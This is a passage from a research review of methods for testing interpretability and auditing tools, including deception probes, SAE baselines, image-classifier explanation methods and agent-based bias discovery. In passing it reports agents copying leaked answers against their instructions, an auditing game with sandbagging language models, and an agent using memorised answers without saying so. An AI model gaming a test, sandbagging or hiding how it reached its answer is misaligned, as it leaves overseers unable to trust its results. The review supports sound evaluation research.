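The comparison used four measures. Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction. Interpretability measures how accurately a language model can predict whether a text activates a latent, given a description of that latent. Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latent that best separates examples of a concept from the rest. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

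The baselines came close on most metrics. Their headline scores were 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The table gives the scores of the BatchTopK versions at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
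| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline result uses the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline does well on all of them. Training usually helps. Across layers, models and baselines, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

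The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction orthogonal to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so this leaves a lot of room for learning. The decoder's high interpretability scores are therefore weak evidence about random directions. With the stricter Frozen Encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

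The sparse probing result matters most for planted features. The Gemma dictionaries had 73,728 latents, and in the Frozen Encoder the best latent for a given concept was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because with so many latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance. An experimenter who searches a whole dictionary for a latent that tracks the initials will probably find a passable one whether or not the SAE has learned anything about them. She can check by running the same audit on the frozen baselines. If they recover the planted feature as often as the trained SAE does, the recoveries are not evidence that the SAE's learned features were responsible.

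### Judges who accept too much

A judge may accept a description that is vague, or that fits the same passages for another reason. The hardest case to rule out is a description of the label itself. At an agreement rate of 0.95, "misleading passages" fits 95% of the training passages with initials, and 95% of the passages it fits have initials. It would pass any sensible thresholds, but it describes only what the probe is supposed to detect. The judge should therefore use passages in which the script has added the initials to a random half of each class.

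Language models often act as judges, and the form of the question can make them lenient. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent that explains what individual components of a language model do. To score it on six tasks, they had GPT-5 match each of the agent's explanations to one published by human researchers. Each task had between two and seven published explanations to choose from. A judge picking at random would be right half the time with two options and 14% of the time with seven, so accuracy is not directly comparable across tasks.

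Letting the judge answer "none of these" would help, and so would adding decoys, which are reports from clean twins and from probes with other planted features. If the judge doesn't know which reports are decoys, the experimenter can count how many of them the judge accepts as descriptions of the initials.

The experimenter can also test a description by using it. Someone who has read only the report edits new passages to fit it, perhaps by adding "Best wishes, Anna" at the end, and the experimenter measures the flip rate. If "J.R." flips 75% of passages and "Best wishes, Anna" flips 5%, then "personal sign-offs" is too broad. It most likely passed the precision threshold because the test passages contained few other sign-offs.

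Planting avoids one problem that Haklay and colleagues ran into, which is that the published answer may be wrong. Earlier research had labelled one component of Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

### Hints in the prompt or the data

A leaked answer can inflate an agent's score. *ReplicationBench* (2025) tests whether language-model agents can reproduce the results of astrophysics papers when the key numbers are hidden from the manuscripts. When the numbers were left visible, some agents scored 15% to 20% higher or more by copying them, against their instructions and often after several failed attempts at the real calculation. An audit prompt can leak the answer in less obvious ways, such as through a file called "initials_probe" or a worked example about signatures.

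The auditor may also know the answer already. Haklay and colleagues built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1, and found that Claude could list the components involved in one of the six tasks, and their roles, without running any experiments. The agent had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not reuse the original paper's terms, so a reader of its work would not have noticed. For another task, Claude could guess something close to the published algorithm.

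One test of how much the agent relied on memory mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. The agent's accuracy fell sharply once the shuffled share passed 70%, so memory alone does not explain its success. With smaller shares, accuracy barely changed, which could mean that the agent was relying on memory or that the unshuffled results were enough.

A language model may guess a newly planted feature even though no published paper mentions it, because length, punctuation and formatting are well-known confounds. Before the audit, the experimenter can ask the same model, without access to the probe or its data, which accidental features a deception probe might rely on. If the model lists the planted feature, such as sign-offs, she should plant a different one or at least subtract the rate of correct guesses from the recovery rate.

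The labelled training passages can also provide hints, since the auditor can find the initials there without looking at the probe. Testing the auditor on a clean twin does not reveal this, because the twin's own training passages lack the association and the auditor would correctly find nothing. A better control is to give the auditor the planted passages with the twin's weights. If it still reports that the probe relies on initials, it has inferred this from the passages rather than the weights.

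### Features that the probe ignores

A tool can make a similar mistake with activations. The initials change the activations of every passage that contains them, so an SAE latent for initials may be among the most active on those passages whatever the probe does. A tool that ranks latents by activity alone will then list this latent for any probe trained on those activations. Ranking latents by z_i(w·d_i), their contribution to the probe's score, would put it near the bottom for a probe that ignores it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this kind of mistake as a mismatch between what a method measures and what people conclude from it.

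The control keeps the passages and activations the same and changes only the probe. The experimenter could use a probe for an unrelated property, such as past tense, after checking that adding the initials does not change that probe's output. If the tool still reports the initials, it is describing what the model represents rather than what the probe uses.

Some tools may also tend to give certain answers regardless of the evidence. A language model asked about a deception probe might often mention hedging or an evasive tone. If the experimenter happens to plant hedging, such a tool will recover it nearly every time. Taylor and colleagues found an example in SAE latents for whole language models. The most active latent in the original Llama 3.3 70B, which was not sandbagging, concerned refusing unethical requests, although the tests contained no explicit refusals. They note that an auditor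 could have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging.

Clean twins are the right control here, since the tool should give its usual answer for them as well. But the experimenter has to measure a twin's flip rate before counting that answer as a false alarm. Some of Klein's twins did respond to the feature, and for a twin like that the answer is correct.

### Choosing the report after the answer is known

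Most discovery tools have settings, such as which layer to read and how many latents to consider. If the false-alarm rate is 30% and an experimenter tries five settings, the chance that at least one produces a false match is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, assuming the runs are independent. Even an honest experimenter can make this mistake by adjusting the tool after each miss and stopping after a hit.

Taylor and colleagues say they examined SAEs only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, and that success under those conditions is not strong evidence that the auditing team could have won. One latent, labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", was more active in a sandbagging model during the tests, but it was not among the most active latents that an auditor would have inspected.

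The remedy is to tune the tool on features planted for practice and then freeze its settings. The auditor submits its report before anyone reveals the answer, and the experimenter scores that report even if a later run does better. Taylor and colleagues first held a trial game with simpler models, which also let them check for leaks between the teams. For the final audit, the experimenter needs features that she did not use for practice, because settings tuned to find initials, for example, may not work as well for other features.

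## Explanation methods tested on hidden image artefacts

Planting a feature and then comparing tests for a named feature with open discovery goes back to a study of image classifiers. By 2022, researchers had used explanation methods to catch several classifiers relying on irrelevant features, such as one that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Yet people in other studies struggled to find such problems with similar methods. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, suggested that the successes came when researchers already knew or suspected what to look for. To test this, they planted artefacts in images and tried the methods with and without that knowledge.

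The tests used whole classifiers rather than probes, and the explanation methods tested are older than most current discovery tools. None of the methods in the main tests produces a verbal description of a candidate feature.

### The planted artefacts

The study used photographs of ten dog breeds, knee radiographs graded from 0 to 4 for arthritis, and hand radiographs, which the classifiers sorted into five age groups. The researchers tied one class at a time to an artefact, which was a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand radiographs of children before puberty, although a hospital's name has no medical connection with a child's age.

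Adebayo and colleagues checked each classifier with a spurious score, which is the flip rate for the artefact's class. A classifier counted as relying on the artefact if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three artefacts. The gap between the thresholds excludes doubtful cases, but it also limits the results to near-total reliance. A classifier with a score of 0.4 would be in neither group, and Klein's measurements suggest that partial reliance is common in probes. Adebayo and colleagues also note that a normal model could still rely on something else in the data, because they ruled out only the artefacts they had planted.

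### How the explanation methods work

Feature attribution methods produce a heatmap of the pixels that matter for a prediction. The study tested four of them:

- Gradient measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradients for 50 copies of the image with random noise added.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one.
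- Guided Backpropagation traces the gradient back through the network but discards negative values on the way.

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, requires the user to supply a concept. To test for the hospital tag, the user collects images with tags and images without, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at some layer. This classifier is a probe, and its weight vector v serves as the direction for "tag". If h is an image's activation and f_k(h) is the score for class k, TCAV calculates

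∇f_k(h)·v,

which is how fast the class score rises as the activation moves in the tag direction. If the network represents tags but ignores them, this number should be near zero.

Training-point ranking finds the training images that most affected the model's loss on a given test image. With ℓ as the loss, the influence of training image x_i on test image x_t is approximately

−∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i),

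where the gradients are with respect to the model's weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues calculated them for a logistic regression that took the network's activations as input and imitated its outputs. The two sets of outputs had a correlation of 0.87. This is the part of the study closest to auditing a probe, although the regression learned from another classifier's outputs instead of from labels.

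### What the heatmaps highlighted

Adebayo and colleagues scored the heatmaps with three measures, all of which use a similarity index called SSIM that equals 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

- Agreement with the known answer compares an affected model's heatmap for an image with the artefact to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the artefact. This is the named case, and a high score is good.
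- The cause-for-concern measure compares affected and normal models on ordinary images without the artefact. A high score is bad, because someone who sees only such images would have no reason to suspect the affected model.
- The false-alarm measure compares affected and normal models on images with the artefact. A high score is bad, because it means that a normal model's heatmap looks like an affected one's. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

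Each cell of the table gives the scores for hands, knees and dogs, in that order.

| Artefact and method | Known answer, affected model | Known answer, normal model | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gradient | 0.65 / 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.76 | 0.37 / 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.59 |
| Tag, SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.73 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.55 / 0.47 / 0.64 |
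| Tag, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.47 / 0.79 | 0.46 / 0.41 / 0.77 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.68 |
| Tag, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.81 | 0.75 / 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.69 / 0.73 |
| Blur, Gradient | 0.21 / 0.13 / 0.29 | – | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.38 | 0.48 / 0.36 / 0.55 |
| Blur, SmoothGrad | 0.20 / 0.18 / 0.30 | – | 0.29 / 0.22 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.38 / 0.56 |
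| Blur, Integrated Gradients | 0.19 / 0.17 / 0.31 | – | 0.24 / 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.47 / 0.33 / 0.47 |
| Blur, Guided Backpropagation | 0.13 / 0.31 / 0.35 | – | 0.64 / 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.58 / 0.73 |

The heatmaps highlight the tag in affected models, but also in models that ignore it. On the dog photographs, Gradient's heatmaps matched the tag slightly better for normal models (0.76) than for affected ones (0.71). A user who saw a bright tag on such a heatmap would learn almost nothing about whether the classifier relied on it. Guided Backpropagation agrees best with the known answer but also produces the most false alarms. Earlier research found that heatmaps from methods of this type hardly depend on the network's later layers, so Guided Backpropagation may mostly be tracing visible edges.

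The stripe gave results similar to the tag's. The blur was much harder, and agreement with the known answer never rose above 0.35. The paper's appendix also lists scores under an undefined label, "SISM-GT", which suggests that they measure the same kind of agreement. If so, agreement for the blur on hand radiographs was 0.49 to 0.92, which would contradict the low scores in the table.

The cause-for-concern scores are meant to represent the unnamed case, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the heatmaps give no sign of an unknown tag or stripe. The tag scores do not clearly support this conclusion. For three of the four methods, they lie between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the heatmaps for affected and normal models did look different. But the scale is a poor guide here because its baseline is the similarity of unrelated images.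 Two normal models trained from different random starting points might also produce heatmaps with a similarity of only 0.4. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind, but their tables do not compare normal models with each other.

Even a real difference might not help much in practice. An auditor with one suspicious classifier has no normal version to compare it with, and an odd-looking heatmap does not identify a hospital tag as the cause.

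### Results for TCAV and training-point ranking

For the hand radiographs, the researchers used TCAV with the tag, stripe and blur as concepts, along with parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and finger joints. When they supplied the artefact as a concept, a statistical test detected reliance on the tag and the stripe but missed the blur. When they compared only the scores for parts of the hand, the test found no significant difference between affected and normal models. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

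Training-point ranking worked for all three artefacts if the user started from a test image that contained the artefact. For affected models, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it. But a common quality check for such rankings is the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image, and this share also rose in affected models. This makes sense because every training image with the tag belongs to one class. Someone who did not know about the tag could take the higher share as evidence that the model was sound.

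### What 200 participants made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, while 52 reported no familiarity with the field. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group that heard about possible spurious signals or a group that did not. Participants saw explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or training-point ranking, or only the model's predictions as a control. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. These are the median ratings:

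| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Affected model, not told | Affected model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who knew about possible spurious signals and used TCAV rejected the affected model, with a median of 2. Participants who were not told about these signals did not reject it with any method.

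The explanations may still have had some effect on that group. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median rating was a point lower for the affected model than for the normal one, while people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4. Training-point ranking also lowered the rating of the normal model, so it may just have made people more cautious. In the control group, participants who knew about possible spurious signals unexpectedly rated the affected model above the normal one. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle much of this. A low rating also does not show that a participant found the artefact, because they could distrust the model without noticing it.

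### Failures that follow from the test

TCAV could hardly have succeeded in the unnamed case, because it scores only the concepts that a user supplies. A score for "wrist" should not be expected to reveal a hospital tag. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, leaves automatic concept discovery to future work. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and treat it as part of their argument, since a practitioner who receives an unfamiliar model has to decide which concepts to test.

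Once someone supplied the hospital tag as a concept, TCAV detected reliance on it with few false alarms, so the result does not show that TCAV would fail as part of an automated tool. A person or an agent could propose "hospital tag" as a candidate and use TCAV to check it. The blur is more worrying, because TCAV missed it even when it was supplied as a concept, and a better source of candidates would not have fixed that.

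An early method called ACE tries to find concepts for TCAV automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. Adebayo and colleagues tested only the segmentation. It was ineffective for the stripe and the blur, and it isolated the tag in 25% of the images. That might be enough for the tag, since ACE needs a group of similar segments rather than one from every image. But no later step can rank a concept that the tool never generates. The same applies to a language model that never proposes the planted feature.

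The cause-for-concern measure has a different problem because it uses ordinary images, which may contain no trace of the artefact for a method to find. Suppose a unit in the network computes max(0, t − c), where t measures how tag-like the corner of the image is and c is a threshold. Without a tag, t is below c, so the unit's output and gradient are both zero. The classifier could rely heavily on this unit, yet no gradient method would show that on an image without a tag.

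A linear probe is easier to audit in this respect. The gradient of its score with respect to the activation is its weight vector w for every input, whether or not the planted feature is present. A method that uses the weights could therefore find the initials "J.R." without a passage that contains them, if it could translate the direction into words. A method that ranks contributions to the score would still need passages with the initials. The failure on ordinary images therefore does not apply to probes in general. In most audits of a planted probe, the auditor can also see the training data, so inputs with the feature are readily available.

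In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations of ordinary images contain a trace of the artefact a model has learned. They trained 100 affected and 100 normal classifiers on simple synthetic images of shapes, with a square, a stripe or noise as the artefact. They then trained another classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on models it had not seen. With Integrated Gradients heatmaps for ordinary images from classes unconnected with the artefact, it was right 59% to 69% of the time on one dataset and 98% to 100% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. People could see no obvious sign of the artefact in the heatmaps from the second dataset.

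So explanations of ordinary images can contain information about an unknown artefact. But the classifier that extracted this information was trained using many models with that same artefact, which an auditor would not have. It also couldn't identify the artefact, and it may have responded to any consistent effect of training on altered images.

Cardozo and colleagues also point out that the original measures lack a baseline. On a toy task, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for agreement with the known answer, and perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. With their own method, the noise scored 51% and the perfect heatmaps 82%. Similarity scores for heatmaps therefore need a random baseline, just as SAE scores do.

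### Later tests

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about some heatmaps. They added tags, bright lines or a partial occlusion to between 0% and 100% of the chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart. Using only images where adding the artefact changed the prediction, they measured how much of the artefact lay within the highest-scoring 10% of each heatmap's pixels. SHAP, which estimates how much each region of an image contributes to the prediction, did extremely well on tags but poorly on lines. Attri-Net, a classifier designed to produce its own heatmaps, had the best overall balance. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model relied on the artefact, which fits the false alarms in the earlier study. However, the researchers used the artefact's known location to score the heatmaps, so this was a named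 test. They left experiments with people to future work.

Bastings and colleagues ran the comparable test for text, checking whether attribution methods ranked the planted tokens above all others. The best method depended on the classifier. Ranking tokens by the length of their gradient put at least 99% of the planted tokens at the top in seven of nine tests on BERT, but only about half in six of nine tests on the LSTM. Multiplying the gradient by the input found every planted token in the LSTM when a single token determined the label, but only 29% to 59% in BERT. A method's good result on one kind of classifier is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, including a probe.

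Heatmaps can also be a source of candidates. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a 2019 method that clusters the heatmaps of many images to reveal the strategies a classifier uses. A user can then look at a few clusters instead of thousands of heatmaps, but still has to work out what the heatmaps in each cluster have in common.

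Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, automate more of that work. Their tool isolates the parts of a recording that explain a classifier's decision, several audio-language models describe them, and a language model extracts the concepts that recur. They tested it on datasets with and without controlled spurious correlations, and report that it reliably found the shortcuts the classifiers had learned, such as using laughter to predict applause. Unlike TCAV, the tool doesn't need a person to supply "laughter" as a concept, but a person still has to decide which extracted concepts are spurious.

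## Automated discovery in image classifiers

In the tests on hospital tags and blurred backgrounds, someone had to think of the artefact before using TCAV to check for it. Newer tools generate candidates automatically, and researchers have tested several of them on image classifiers whose spurious feature they already knew.

Most of these tests use standard datasets. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the kind of bird. In CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, the usual task is to identify blond people, and gender predicts the answer. Colored MNIST gives each handwritten digit a colour that usually matches its label. These spurious features are well known in the field, which could help any tool that contains a language model.

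### Reading a probe's weights

BEE, a method by Păduraru and colleagues, comes closest to an audit of a probe because it ranks keywords against the weights of a linear probe. It first filters out keywords related to a class, and it ends the ranked list where the scores stop falling steeply. It needs the training data, labels and class names.

Păduraru and colleagues explain the method in terms of drift, which is how far training moves each class's weights from the embedding of the class name. But the ranking uses the final weights rather than the drift itself. Let n_k be the embedding of the name of class k and Δ_k the change during training. With two classes, the score of a concept c for class 1 is

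(n_1 − n_2)·M(c) + (Δ_1 − Δ_2)·M(c),

or zero if this sum is negative. Only the second term comes from training. "Water" is probably closer to "waterbird" than to "landbird" before the probe sees any data, so it could rank highly even if the planted association had no effect. Scoring the same phrases with the untrained weights and subtracting the result would isolate the drift. Păduraru and colleagues argue that the training data matter more than the embedding model, because concepts that BEE found on ImageNet also misled networks trained independently of CLIP.

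On Waterbirds, BEE returned "forest", "bamboo" and "grass" for land birds and "water", "lake" and "boat" for water birds, which clearly match the known backgrounds. On CelebA, it returned "man", "hat", "shirt" and "dark" for people who were not blond. "Dark" may describe their hair, in which case the filter failed to remove a phrase about the target. BEE returned nothing for blond people. Păduraru and colleagues argue that this is correct because feminine features did not push the classifier towards either answer.

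One measure of success is whether adding the discovered concepts to CLIP's text prompts improves its classifications. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 35.2% to 50.3%. Keywords from B2T, a method that analyses misclassified images, raised it to 48.1%. This is weak evidence about the trained probe, because the test uses CLIP without it. The result mostly shows that the concepts describe something important in the pictures.

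A more relevant experiment removes every counterexample from the training data, so that q = 1, and trains the probe with a penalty that keeps all classes equally similar to each reported concept. If BEE has found the concepts the probe uses, the penalty should improve worst-group accuracy, which is shown in the table. For CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the probe used text embeddings.

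| Penalty during training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Random concepts unrelated to the classes | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
| BEE's concepts | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

The random concepts make this a fair test, and BEE's concepts did clearly better than the random ones on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA, BEE's concepts made almost no difference. On Waterbirds, the probe still misclassified about 42% of the worst group, so either the list was incomplete or the penalty did not remove all of the probe's reliance on the listed concepts.

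Păduraru and colleagues also checked some candidates by changing the input. An ImageNet classifier recognised the peafowl in every generated picture, but when the prompt added firemen, it recognised the peafowl in only 5.3% of pictures and labelled 93.4% as a fire truck. The pictures with firemen also differ from the originals in composition, so more than one feature changed. The researchers chose this example as one of three to test at scale, so it illustrates what BEE can find but can't be used to estimate how often BEE is right.

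The effect was much smaller in a test on chest X-ray notes. BEE had linked "chest examination" to the absence of medical findings. Adding the phrase to every note raised recall for "no finding" by 2.1% and lowered recall for "finding" by 2.2%. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but they are probably too small to meet any sensible minimum flip rate for a planted feature. So a concept can rank highly in the weights but change few decisions.

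BEE can report only phrases in its vocabulary, which for images comes from captions. A captioning model would probably mention a boat and might mention a hospital tag, but would be unlikely to describe a slightly blurred background.

### Using errors to find concepts

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* avoids this limit by taking its candidates from the network's activations. It examines whole classifiers and needs a held-out set of images with class labels.

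For each class, the method cuts the images that the classifier assigns to that class into patches and records their activations. Non-negative matrix factorisation then expresses these activations as combinations of 8 or 10 concept vectors. Next, the method takes each misclassified image with activation a and correct label y, and moves the activation in the direction that reduces the loss L:

a′ = a − d∇_a L.

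The method sets negative entries to zero, then finds which concepts are active in a and in a′. For class y and a given concept, let E_FN be the share of false negatives in which the step from a to a′ adds the concept, minus the share in which it removes the concept. Let E_FP be the share of false positives in which the step removes the concept, minus the share in which it adds the concept. The concept's bias score is the average of E_FN and E_FP, and the method flags any concept that scores above 0.55.

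The reasoning is that a water bird still looks like a water bird when the classifier misses it, so the image probably lacks the usual background. A land bird that the classifier takes for a water bird probably has water behind it.

The mathematics is simpler than it looks. The method reads the activations just before the network's final linear layer. With two classes, if p is the probability assigned to the correct class and w_y and w_o are the weights of the correct and the other class, then

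a′ = a + d(1 − p)(w_y − w_o).

Every false negative of a given class therefore moves in the same direction. Because p is below 0.5 for an error and d is 20,000, the step is at least 10,000 times the difference in weights, and should be much larger than the original activation. The concepts active afterwards then depend almost entirely on the weights, and the image affects the result only through the concepts that were active before.

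Suppose the weights favour a water concept that is absent from 90% of the water birds the classifier misses and present in 90% of the land birds it mistakes for water birds. This concept scores about (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9. If both figures are 20% for a wing-shape concept, it scores about 0.2, even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

The same calculation would work for a linear probe, except that language model activations are often negative, which rules out this factorisation. SAE latents, which are non-negative, could replace the factorisation. The need for errors is a harder problem, because the auditor would have to create or collect passages that break the planted association.

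### What the errors recovered

In the training data for all three datasets, the spurious feature agreed with the label 95% of the time. On Colored MNIST, a concept counted as aligned with the colour if its cosine similarity with an estimated colour direction was at least 0.55. Biased models consistently produced such a concept. An image classifier then suggested names for the flagged concepts, and its top five included the right colour for every digit except nine, whose colour was grey. In ten runs, the method never flagged a concept for this digit, perhaps because the network treated grey as the default and did not represent it strongly.

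On Waterbirds, a concept counted as aligned if at least 85% of the pixels in its most active patches were background. The method again reliably found an aligned concept, and concepts above the 0.55 threshold consisted mostly of background.

| Class | BEE | Gradient method, examples |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird | forest, bamboo, ground, field, log | bamboo, lesser bullrush, damselfly |
| Water bird | swimming, water, lake, flying, boat | wave, gray whale, sea |
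| Blond | none | human hair, body hair, hair wig |
| Not blond | hat, man, actor, person, dark | lip, eyebrow, make up, forehead |

The discovery named "gray whale" is good, but the name is poor because the data contain no whales. A judge might reject the discovery after seeing only the names, but would recognise the sea in the patches.

CelebA is harder to score. No flagged concept had a correlation above 0.4 with gender, and the average was 0.163, compared with 0.124 for other concepts. The flagged concepts covered hair, eyes, lips and dark backgrounds. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* suggests that gender is spread over the whole face, so a patch-based method finds only pieces of it, such as long hair or eye make-up. Under a rule that required the answer "gender", this would be a miss. A looser rule might accept "eye make-up", but it would also need to cover "hair", which the classifier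 should be using to predict hair colour.

The paper therefore tests whether removing the flagged concepts from the activations improves worst-group accuracy. The table compares this with a control, removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts. For Colored MNIST, the held-out images had the same colour association as the biased training data.

| Classifier | No removal | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
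|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST, biased | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Colored MNIST, unbiased | 88.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% |

The gains are 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. The Waterbirds result is fairly convincing because removing random concepts did not help. On CelebA, the random control's standard error is 17.9 points, more than twice its 8.4-point difference from the targeted result, so removing almost any concepts might have worked as well.

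Colored MNIST shows the opposite problem. The method identified the colours well, but removing them lowered accuracy on the worst group, possibly because the same directions also carried information about digit shape. Improvement in accuracy is therefore an unreliable measure of discovery, since a tool can find the planted feature and still fail this test if the network encodes that feature together with the target.

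The experiment with unbiased Colored MNIST models also provides a count of false alarms, which is rare in this literature. The method flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per unbiased model, depending on the held-out data, compared with 2.7 to 5.7 per biased model. The false alarms had almost no correlation with colour, so they would not count as false recoveries under a strict matching rule, but an auditor would still have had to investigate them. No concept in the unbiased models scored above 0.7, so a higher threshold would have removed these alarms but would also have missed more real biases.

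### An agent that runs its own experiments

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) instead uses a language model agent, SAIA, to find the visual attributes a classifier relies on. SAIA runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never sees the classifier's weights or activations. It is told which object the classifier should detect, and can obtain the classifier's score for any image. It can also retrieve the highest-scoring images from ImageNet, generate new images, edit existing ones and request descriptions of what several images have in common.

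Suppose the classifier is meant to detect ties. SAIA might notice that the highest-scoring images show offices, propose that offices matter, and edit the backgrounds to see whether the scores change. Once it reaches a conclusion, a separate instance of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score highly and ten for images that should not. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA examines the exceptions and starts another round. Most runs take two to four rounds, and the limit is ten.

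The benchmark has 130 classifiers that rely on 18 kinds of attribute, including colours, materials, settings and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each classifier joins an existing object detector to a second model that checks for the chosen attribute, so its bias is built in rather than trained. For example, a "bird detector that relies on beaches" gives the bird detector's normal score if the second model detects a beach, and a reduced score if it does not.

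Constructing the reliance directly makes the right answer certain and does not disadvantage a tool that only queries the classifier. But this reliance is simpler than anything a probe is likely to learn. It follows a short English description by design and never competes with the target during training. The test would not be meaningful for a tool that reads weights or activations, because no single trained network contains the association.

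The description of the strength setting α is also inconsistent. The main text says that the classifier multiplies its score by α when the attribute is missing, and that a higher α means stronger reliance. These cannot both be true, since multiplying by 0.9 lowers the score by only 10%. An appendix shows accuracy falling as α rises, and 0.9 is the harsh setting in the experiments, so the multiplier is almost certainly 1 − α. A missing attribute would then cut the score by 90% at α = 0.9 and by half at α = 0.5. The same appendix labels α = 1 as "no discount", which looks like a mistake.

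### How well the agent did

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three baselines. One describes the highest-scoring images without running experiments, another runs experiments but does not test its conclusion, and the third chooses the best of ten such runs. For their main measure, they generated 20 new images from a description and calculated how often the description correctly predicted a high or low score. SAIA beat all three baselines at both settings of α, and its scores rose over successive rounds towards those of the true descriptions.

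This measure closely resembles the test SAIA uses to decide whether to continue, so it favours SAIA. It can also give an inaccurate description a high rating. If a classifier responds to wooden benches, "traditional park benches" may predict the classifier's scores quite well because many park benches are made of wood.

Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which of two descriptions was closer to the truth. At α = 0.9, it chose SAIA's over a baseline's 59% to 62% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% expected by chance. This figure does not measure how often SAIA recovered the planted feature, because GPT-4 had to choose even if both descriptions were right or both were wrong. An excellent tool could therefore score close to 50% against another excellent tool.

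The counts are clearer for ten extra classifiers that depend on two attributes. When the classifier required both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA identified both in four of five cases, and the agent without self-testing did so in none. With only five cases, the one-sided 95% lower bound on SAIA's success rate is about 34%. When either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in one case, one in another, and neither in the remaining three. Confounds could be similarly hard to identify in a probe that relies on several, each sufficient by itself, because the score would stay high when any one of them was removed.

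The instructions make the task easier than a real audit. They tell SAIA that the classifier has biases, list broad categories such as settings and demographics, and give two examples of a finished answer, a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on a beach. The benchmark includes white objects and beach settings, so for some classifiers the instructions contain the planted attribute, although with a different object.

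Every classifier in the main benchmark relies on a planted spurious feature, so the results cannot give a false-alarm rate. An agent told to look for biases in a normal tie detector might well report one. Adding ordinary object detectors without the second model would be an easy way to measure this rate, though the experimenter would first need to check them for biases of their own.

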